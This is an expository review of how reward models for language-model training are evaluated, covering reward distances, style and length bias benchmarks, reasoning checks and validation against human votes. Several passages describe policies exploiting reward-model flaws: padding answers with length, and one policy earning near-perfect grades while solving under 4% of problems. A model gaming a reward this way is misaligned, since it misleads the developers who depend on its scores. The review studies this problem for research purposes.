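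The rescaling, by contrast, should use one factor for all prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that giving each prompt its own scale changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for leaving the starting model. Separate scales would also hide how much more is at stake on some prompts than on others.

Centering is the wrong choice if a developer needs to compare answers to different prompts, for instance to keep the best answers from a large pool. That comparison depends on the level of the scores, which preference pairs don't determine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplies the missing information by also recording whether each answer exceeds two fixed standards of quality.

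### Low error on the data, high regret in use

A reward model with a tiny average error on the data, measured against the true scores, doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the average can hide a large error on a rare answer. Suppose a language model's answers all have quality 5, except for one in 10,000 that has quality 1. If the reward model scores that bad answer 11 and every other answer correctly, its average error is 0.001 points, but a policy that maximizes the score gives the bad answer every time.

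EPIC's bound accounts for this through $K$, which is at least 10,000 here. Collecting more data lowers the average error, but unless that error reaches zero, a rare enough answer can still have a greatly inflated score.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps by limiting how much training can raise the probability of a rare answer. In the example, the bad answer scores 6 points higher, so the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies its odds by $e^{6/\beta}$. With β = 1 the bad answer appears 4% of the time, but with β = 0.5 it appears 94% of the time.

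The penalty alone gives no guarantee either. With the same average error of 0.001, an answer that appears once in a million could be overrated by 1,000 points. Keeping that answer to less than half of the policy's output would require a β above 72. At that β, a real 4-point advantage raises an answer's odds by only 6%, so the policy would learn almost nothing. Limiting the scores works better. If no answer can score above 10, the once-in-a-million answer appears about 0.015% of the time at β = 1.

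*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward distance to decide when to stop training. The distance is the angle between the true and learned rewards after removing differences that don't change how policies rank, which makes it a STARC distance. If the angle is at most θ, the method stops training once the learned reward's rate of increase, per unit of change in the policy's behavior, falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the steepest rate.

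In small artificial environments, further optimization eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the decline every time. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on θ, and if the limit is too low, the protection can fail completely.

### Use with language models

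Ordinary reward-model evaluation does not use these distances, for two reasons. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that include ground-truth rewards, but preference datasets do not include them. The evaluator must also choose which answers to compare, and, as with ranking accuracy, a different choice can change which of two models looks better.

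To get around the first obstacle, Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's builders could train one very good reward model on a large amount of human data and measure other models against it. If that reference is within 0.05 of the truth and a new model is within 0.10 of the reference, the new model is within 0.15 of the truth. But the builders would still need some true scores to establish the 0.05 figure.

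*Learning from Failures* is one recent attempt to use such a distance on language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) compares recovered reward scores $\hat r$ with ground-truth scores $r$ using a measure it calls STARC:

$$\min_{a>0,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat r_i - (a\,r_i + b)\big)^2$$

This measure differs from the distance of Skalse and colleagues, despite its name. It fits one shift $b$ to all the outputs, so differences in level between prompts count as errors. It also rescales only the true scores, so halving every recovered score cuts the result to a quarter. A useless model that gives every answer the same score can get arbitrarily close to zero, the perfect result, because the fit can make $a$ very small.

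The Pearson correlation that Wen and colleagues tested is closer to the original idea, but it predicted outcomes only about as well as rank correlations did.

Robotics researchers still use EPIC, with mixed results. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its fine-tuning method brought rewards computed by vision-language models, which process images and text, closer to the true reward in every environment tested. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), however, a reward's distance from the reference reward had almost no overall correlation with how well the trained policy did. The Spearman correlations were −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. A policy can learn a task well from a reward that doesn't resemble the reference, so a large distance is weak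 evidence that a policy trained on that reward will perform badly.

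## Can a measure tell whether a reward model is right for the right reason?

Tests that change the style of an answer but not its content can show whether a reward model relies on length or formatting, and most reward models do. Checking a reward model's written reasoning may predict the quality of a policy trained with it better than measuring its accuracy does, but the main evidence comes from only seven policies.

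### How style comes to stand in for quality

Reward models learn to reward style because it helps them predict the labels. Preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, so a model that favors longer answers ranks many training pairs correctly regardless of their content. Other features can also work as shortcuts. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, list bold text, exclamation marks, extra paragraphs and words repeated from the prompt. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, add a confident tone and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

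Training amplifies such shortcuts through overoptimization. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points if an answer is correct and 0.5 points for every 100 words. If the answers in a test pair never differ by more than 200 words, length changes the difference between their scores by at most 1 point, so the model ranks every pair with one right and one wrong answer correctly and its accuracy is 100%. But a policy can gain 2.5 points by adding 500 words of padding, which is more than it gains from being correct and usually easier.

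Shinoda and colleagues observed this growth in length. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained two language models on those pairs with DPO. With three uncorrected reward models, the trained models' answers were 11 to 28% longer than before this training. When they subtracted a length penalty from the scores of two of the reward models, answers became shorter than the starting model's in three of four cases.

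### Correct answers in a plainer style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built test pairs in which correctness and style vary separately. For chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with a factual error, and human annotators checked both. In one pair, the wrong answer differs only in naming quantum entanglement instead of quantum superposition. A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it scored a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. For mathematics and code, the team sampled many answers from GPT-4o and used automatic checks to find a right one and a wrong one. Each safety pair contains either a proper refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal.

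Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts. Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons where the styles match. Easy accuracy covers the three where the right answer has the richer style, and hard accuracy covers the three where the wrong answer does.

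| Reward model | Tested by | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that rewards only style | – | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Liu and colleagues | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| FsfairX | Shinoda and colleagues | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, corrected for length | Shinoda and colleagues | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
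| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Shinoda and colleagues | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |

A hard accuracy near 50% means that about half the time, the wrong answer's richer style leads the reward model to score it above the correct answer. Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 models that Liu's team tested in 2024, but its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

Average accuracy can hide a bias toward style, because the bias raises accuracy on easy comparisons and lowers it on hard ones. Skywork and Nemotron have almost the same average, but the gap between easy and hard accuracy is 42 points for Skywork and 25 for Nemotron. High accuracy on hard comparisons can reflect the opposite bias. One length correction raised FsfairX's hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered its easy accuracy by nearly as much, so the corrected model favors plain answers over elaborate ones.

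More recent reward models still often get these comparisons wrong. INF-ORM, which led RewardBench in December 2025, is only slightly better than chance on hard comparisons. The best of five reward models in *BiasReducer*, a small model from the newer Skywork V2 series, scored 60.0%. But hard accuracies from different papers aren't directly comparable. RM-Mistral-7B scored 34.9% in the 2024 tests and 44.6% in the 2026 ones, perhaps because the two teams weighted the subjects differently.

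Some reward models also do much better on the original RewardBench than on RM-Bench. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists SteerLM-RM-70B at 88.8 on RewardBench and 52.5 on RM-Bench. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.1 and 76.1. That model identifies the differences between two answers and selects the ones that matter before naming a winner.

It is less clear whether RM-Bench predicts the quality of the trained policy. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them using PPO. RM-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with policy performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, against 0.21 for RewardBench scores. With about 12 data points from four policies, neither correlation is statistically significant.

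In the scores that Shinoda and colleagues published for nine versions of their reward models, hard accuracy has a Spearman correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with a length-corrected win rate, but about −0.46 with the ordinary win rate. With only nine versions, neither result is statistically significant. The opposite signs would make sense if hard accuracy predicts whether a policy avoids padding, since a judge may favor padded responses when length is not corrected for.

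### Rewrites that should change nothing

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, while others are artificial, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and both answers. None should change which answer is better, so the benchmark measures how far ranking accuracy drops.

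The ten leading reward models tested consistently lost accuracy, and some fell below 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its result in a box, while the wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so part of the original score came from recognizing the format. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

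Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra loss term that penalizes it for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently.

| RewardBench section | Standard model, original | Standard model, changed | Paraphrase-trained model, original | Paraphrase-trained model, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
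| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on every section of the original benchmark but more accurate on three of the four after the changes. It also led to better answers, both in best-of-64 and when the team fine-tuned a language model on the answers it selected. The answers produced with its help won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced with the standard model. In this case, stability under rewording was a better guide to answer quality than RewardBench accuracy. But the comparison involves only two reward models, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the answers.

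The size of the drops is less informative about everyday use. Outside the safety section, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's score by only 5 to 7 points, compared with 16 to 22 for the other changes.

A reward model can also be stable under rewording and still miss errors. *Reward Under Attack* tested models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often failed to detect deliberately corrupted reasoning. Another model trained to maximize these grades received almost perfect ones while solving less than 4% of problems correctly. Evaluations therefore need both tests that change only the surface of a response and tests that change its content, such as RM-Bench.

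### One right solution among ten

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built the RewardMATH benchmark for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. In RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, so RewardMATH has GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution to reduce the difference in style. It also includes nine incorrect solutions per problem, which *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports came from 14 models. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

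*AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs can exceed 95%, while most reward models score about 30% or less on RewardMATH. Part of this drop comes from RewardMATH's stricter rule, which requires a model to rank the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons, with independent errors, would do this 63% of the time. A pass rate of 30% corresponds to about 87% on single comparisons, so RewardMATH's solutions also seem to be harder to judge. Most language-model judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, largely because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade.

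Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimized policies, while scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs correlate weakly or not at all.

### Checking the stated reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasoning before naming the better answer, so researchers can grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a right verdict reached for the wrong reason. In its example, a user is upset after a failed presentation, and the reward model picks the right answer because that answer uses bullet points, whereas the reference reason is that it shows empathy.

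Their F-Score counts a pair only if the verdict is correct and the reasoning matches the reference:

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons})$$

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, the generative reward model RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate, but its reasons didn't match the comments in 59.0% of its correct verdicts. Its F-Score was therefore 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%. Qwen3-14B was almost as accurate, at 74.1%, but its F-Score was 44.5%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

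Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether a model's reasoning matched them. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of three human raters into one reference. For two other datasets, which had no comments, it was given the correct label and wrote a justification for it. People checked its judgements on 53 HelpSteer3 examples, all with reasoning from Qwen3-14B, and agreed with it closely (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

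Lai and colleagues trained policies from Qwen3-8B with different reward models and averaged each policy's results on eight benchmarks. The starting model averaged 53.9.

| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | F-Score, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
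| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | about 54.8 (inferred) |

The Pearson correlation with the policy's average was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the F-Score. Lai and colleagues don't say how many policies they used, but seven policies reproduce both correlations if the RRM-32B policy averaged about 54.8 and the other six are the ones whose averages they list.

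Much of the F-Score's advantage comes from that one policy. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-Score, which is a negligible difference with only six policies. Training on verdicts alone also moved the F-Score and the policy's average in opposite directions for both sizes of Qwen3, though the average changed little. The F-Score did almost as well on the other two datasets (0.92 and 0.96), but those correlations use the same policies, so they add little independent evidence.

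### Can stated reasons be trusted?

A reward model may give one reason and base its verdict on another. According to *RightDiff*, language models that see both answers while writing criteria often choose criteria that justify a preference they already have. The reference reasons can have the same flaw, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them for two of the datasets after seeing the label.

A measure can arguably be useful without revealing the true cause, as long as it predicts which policy will be better. Some evidence also suggests that the reasons matter. Policies did better by 2.1 and 2.3 points when the reward model had learned from reasons as well as verdicts, although its accuracy was less than 1 point higher. During policy training, the reward depended on the verdict, not on the quality of the reasoning, so learning from reasons must have changed the verdicts in a useful way. This supports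 training on reasons more strongly than it supports using the F-Score to choose among reward models.

Changing a feature is a more direct test of whether it affects a verdict. If a model's stated reason for choosing an answer is empathy, but its choice switches when the bullet points are removed, that reason is incomplete at best. Researchers can also make the change inside the model. *SteerRM* (2026) suppressed internal features linked to formatting in six reward models, which raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 3.4 to 10.3 points but changed normal accuracy by only 1.0 point on average. Those features therefore affected the scores. This method works even for reward models that give no reasons.

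Using a language model to judge the reasons adds that model's biases. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as the judge, found mismatched reasons in just 5.6% of its own correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the lowest rate of any model tested. It may favor reasoning that resembles its own. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that people can prefer the same answer for different valid reasons. They reply that the low mismatch rates of strong models from other developers (11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning) suggest the reasons are fairly objective. But models with similar training could also share blind spots. It would be more convincing if people checked more of the matches, for several reward models.

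### When style is a good reason

People sometimes prefer an answer because of its length or formatting, and a reward model should then respond to those features. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer explanation may help a beginner. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

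RM-Bench largely avoids this problem because its wrong answers contain real errors, which good style shouldn't outweigh. But its labels record which answer is correct, not which one people would choose. In its chat section, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489, so some readers might prefer the much fuller answer despite a small error.

*BiasReducer* includes a test of five reward models on human votes that went against the longer or more formatted answer. The models agreed with only 20 to 51% of those votes. But selecting votes this way makes even a good model look biased. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the longer answer in every pair. A model that always picks the longer answer makes the best possible predictions, yet it would score zero on the 40% of votes in the test. A fair test also needs the votes for the longer or more formatted answer.

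Correcting one stylistic preference can strengthen another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reducing the reward for length may shift training toward sycophancy or a confident tone, so a developer who measures only length could mistake the shift for an improvement.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

Some reward models give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which can show what drives a preference. Suppose the overall score is 0.7 times correctness plus 0.3 times verbosity. An answer that scores 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity gets 3.1, while one that scores 3 for correctness and 4 for verbosity gets 3.3. The second scores higher only because it is longer. If the developer lowers the weight on verbosity to 0.1, the first scores higher, by 2.9 to 2.5.

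This works only if length doesn't also affect the correctness score. Liu and colleagues tested this with Nemotron-340B-Reward by plotting its correctness and verbosity scores for the short and detailed answers in RM-Bench. Ideally, correct answers would get higher correctness scores at either length, and detailed answers would get higher verbosity scores whether or not they were correct. The correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety section. In mathematics and code they overlapped heavily, so a score labeled "correctness" doesn't necessarily measure correctness.

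RM-Bench did not test whether separate scores help predict the quality of a trained policy, since its training experiments used reward models with a single score. A developer can still use separate scores to find faults. For example, if adding empty sentences to an answer raises its correctness score, the model is rewarding length as if it were correctness.

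## How can a measure be checked against human judgement?

The most direct way to check a measure of reward models is to train a language model with each of several reward models, have people vote on the resulting models' answers, and see whether the measure predicted the votes. In the main experiment of this kind, plain ranking accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. But the experiment used only nine reward models, too few to show which of several reasonable measures is best.

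### Labels, simulations and votes

Checking against labels means comparing a reward model's choices with preferences that people have already recorded. This requires no new ratings, and a test set can hold thousands of pairs of answers. A good result shows only that the reward model agrees with those raters about those answers.

A simulation replaces human judgement with a known reward, as Wen and colleagues did when they treated one reward model as the ground truth for nine others. Researchers can then measure exactly how much true reward a policy gained or lost, and can repeat the experiment for dozens of combinations. The results apply to people only if human preferences behave like the known reward.

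Votes on the trained policy come closest to what a developer wants to know. They are also the most expensive evidence, because each data point requires a separate reward model, a training run and thousands of votes. The result also depends on the voters, the base model and the training method.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checks it against new human votes. One part of the benchmark has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote. The other part has 2,555 prompts on mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction-following, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

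The team calculated 12 measures over 12 domains. Seven measures use the human preferences. Accuracy, the usual measure, compares individual answers. The Spearman and Kendall correlations compare two rankings of the 20 chatbots that wrote the answers, one based on the reward model's choices and the other on the human votes. The remaining four compare the chatbots' win rates or test whether the reward model is suitably confident about which chatbot is better. The other five measures, which use the checkable answers, are accuracy, AUC and three summaries of a best-of-K curve.

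To check measures against human judgement, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each using a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly chosen position in its ranking. Over six days on Chatbot Arena, users then cast 12,190 blind votes on answers from the nine trained models and three unmodified ones.

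The table shows the Arena Scores, which come from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The accuracy and Spearman figures are for the hard prompts in the benchmark.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy | Spearman, chatbot ranking | AUC, checkable answers | Arena Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.682 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.615 | 1209 |
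| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.602 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.619 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.599 | 1189 |
| None (the model before training) | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.602 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.547 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.620 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.605 | 1172 |

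Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so training probably did not improve those four, but it may not have harmed them either. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, even the best policy would beat the worst in only 56% of votes.

Accuracy on the human preferences predicted the Arena Scores best, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations were almost unrelated to them. On the checkable answers, AUC was the most predictive measure across benchmarks, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. The best-of-K summaries were less predictive, perhaps because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. Overall, Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes.

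Skywork-Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the nine on hard prompts, yet it ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did. Each chatbot appears in about 520 of those pairs, so errors on individual answers largely cancel out when the reward model's choices are averaged, but they don't cancel in the same way when each choice becomes a training example. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's own summary, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model to train with and Spearman correlation to choose a judge to rank chatbots.

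Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. They put scores for six categories of prompt on a common scale and compared the votes with different points in each reward model's range, from its worst category to its best. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

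Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, probably because the team chose nine popular reward models that all did well on RewardBench. Differences among such high scorers may have little to do with quality. Over a wider range of scores, the original RewardBench largely agrees with PPE's human-preference score, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in PPO training.

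PPE's human-preference data also had an advantage in this test because the test pairs, the final votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on that data might predict votes less well for a product with different users and prompts.

### What nine reward models can settle

A standard approximation shows how uncertain the correlation of 0.77 is. It converts a correlation $r$ from $n$ data points to

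$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.77$ and $n = 9$, $z$ is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. Even with 100 reward models, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.84.

That calculation assumes the team chose one measure in advance, but their charts cover 74 combinations of measure and domain. If all 74 were useless and independent of one another, at least one would reach 0.77 about 43% of the time. The combinations overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower. If they amounted to ten independent measures, it would be about 7%.

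Comparing two measures is harder still. On the hard prompts, the correlation with the votes, calculated from the published scores, is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for the Spearman measure. Williams's test, which compares two correlations calculated on the same items, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for this difference. Since even this large difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, the experiment can't distinguish measures with correlations of 0.70 and 0.80. It therefore can't confirm the apparent advantage of using the weakest categories.

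The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracy and produced the best policies. Without them, the correlation for accuracy on hard prompts falls from 0.71 to 0.28. The experiment supports accuracy on fresh human preferences as a sensible measure and gives some reason to doubt chatbot rankings as a guide to training. It doesn't support a finer ranking of the 12 measures. Frick and colleagues also limit their findings to one base model trained with DPO.

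### When another model stands in for people

A reward model or language-model judge is a risky substitute for human votes because it may share errors with the models under test. In an invented example, the substitute scores each answer by its true quality plus a bonus for length, and the two vary independently with equal variance. Reward model P scores answers in the same way, while Q ignores length but makes random errors with half the variance of true quality. The table gives the accuracy of P and Q if all these quantities are normally distributed.

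| Reward model | Accuracy against the stand-in | Accuracy against true quality |
|---|---|---|
| P, shares the length bias | 100% | 75% |
| Q, makes random errors | 70% | 80% |

The stand-in rates P as perfect, although Q is better. More test pairs would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Real reward models can share errors in this way because many learn from the same public datasets or start from the same language models.

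The choice of stand-in for human judgement can also affect how well a method appears to work. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reweighted benchmark questions so that the total scores would rank language models by helpfulness, using reward models to represent human preferences. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the reweighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with one reward model's ranking but only 0.33 with another's. The method beat the best single benchmark task in pairwise accuracy under the first reward model (78% to 68%) but tied with it under the second (both 62%).

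*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used two different reward models as stand-ins for human judgement. It excluded one of them from the reward models under test when that model served as the stand-in, and it added a check with a GPT judge. If several stand-ins agree, one model's quirks are less likely to explain a result, though all of them could still share a bias that people don't have.

Researchers can also test the judge against people, and this test is most useful on the answers the judge will grade. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of its benchmark pairs. But the two answers in each pair were designed to differ, and the judge then graded answers from policies with only 0.5 billion parameters, where the differences may have been much less obvious.

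*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared judges and people on the answers of a trained policy and its starting model.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy wins | Tie | Trained policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language-model judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Human raters | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

The judges and the human raters both favored the trained policy. Excluding ties, it won 83% of the judges' verdicts and 85% of the human ones, so the judges differed mainly by picking a winner where people saw a tie. The comparison was small and the raters weren't experts.

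An automatic target can also be too crude. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PRMB*, a benchmark for reward models in cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured form of counseling. They had reward models choose among 16 answers and graded each chosen answer with BERTScore, which here measured how closely the answer resembled a counselor's own reply. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and these grades was 0.70 for PRMB and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply only nine reward models, so swapping two neighbors in a benchmark's ranking can be enough to close the gap.

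BERTScore also favors PRMB, because both use counselors' original replies as the standard. A reward model that only recognizes how counselors write would do well on both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. They had three licensed practitioners judge 200 of the benchmark's pairs, and the majority agreed with the label 96% of the time. This supports the labels but not the use of BERTScore to grade the outcomes.

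### Errors and tastes of the voters

Human votes contain errors too, but random errors distort results less than habits that voters share. If one voter in five clicks at random, an answer that 60% of people prefer will win 58% of votes. Random clicking pulls every win rate toward 50%, so a test needs more votes but still tends to rank answers correctly. The PPE experiment collected about 190 votes for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is too wide to show that a policy with a true win rate of 56% is better than its rival, so the Arena Scores have to combine results from many pairings.

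Averaging over more voters doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. A reward model that learned to favor confident writing could therefore agree well with human labels, and the policy trained on it could do well in votes, even if the policy's answers were less accurate. Questions with checkable answers guard against this, which is one reason to report results on them separately.

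Style control tries to remove the effect of presentation from the votes. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(l_A - l_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a policy's score, $l$ measures a feature such as the length of its answer, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature, estimated from all the votes. Suppose two policies write equally good answers, but one wins 60% of votes only because its answers are longer. Without the extra term, that policy would score about 70 points higher than the other. The extra term accounts for the effect of length, so the two policies get equal scores.

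Frick and colleagues controlled for length and for markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. The best policy's lead over the untrained model fell from 38 points to 32, and the order of the policies barely changed. Measures based on human preferences predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well than the original ones, while measures based on checkable answers predicted both equally well. Length and formatting therefore explain some of the gains, but not most. The adjustment doesn't cover tone and, like other corrections for length, it can remove real quality.

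The votes also reflect who took part. Voters wrote their own prompts on a website for comparing chatbots, so they may not resemble a developer's customers. About 55% of the prompts in PPE's human-preference test set are in English. An estimated 6,120 people cast the 12,190 votes, and the median voter cast one. That is too few votes per person to tell whether people would repeat their choices or whether groups of users consistently disagree.

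### Allowing for uncertainty in the human ranking

Researchers who evaluate machine-translation metrics have a way to give less weight to uncertain human rankings. Ordinary pairwise accuracy, applied to pairs of translation systems, treats a narrow human preference as firmly as a clear one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which compares degrees of confidence instead:

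$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1 - \big|p^{\text{human}}_{ij} - p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of systems, and $p_{ij}$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the data favor system $i$ over system $j$ according to a significance test. A value of 0.5 means neither is ahead. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that the result depends on both the order of the systems and the size of the differences between them.

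The same calculation would work for policies. The human figures below come from the published Arena Scores and their margins of error, treated as independent, while the benchmark's confidence is invented.

| Policies, named by reward model | Human confidence in the first | Benchmark's confidence in the first | Plain credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B and Nemotron | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
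| Athene-70B and Athene-8B | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 |
| InternLM2-20B and Nemotron | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.49 |

Plain accuracy penalizes the benchmark equally for the first and third pairs. Its error on the first pair is serious, because people clearly preferred the Athene policy. On the third pair, the votes hardly favor either policy, so the benchmark is penalized mainly for overconfidence. This matters for the PPE experiment, where the votes clearly separate only about 24 of the 36 pairs of trained policies.

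In tests on translation data, the soft version gave more stable results when the researchers reduced the number of systems or human ratings. It also produced fewer ties between metrics and found more statistically significant differences between them. It would make better use of nine policies, but nine is still a small sample, and the soft version can't correct a bias that all the voters share.

### Tests on live products

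The closest evidence since 2024 comes from companies that compare offline scores with the behavior of real users. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different models and compares how those users behave. These tests cover far more people than a voting website does. But a user who returns to a chatbot or reacts with an emoji hasn't compared two answers, so behavior is only indirect evidence of preference.

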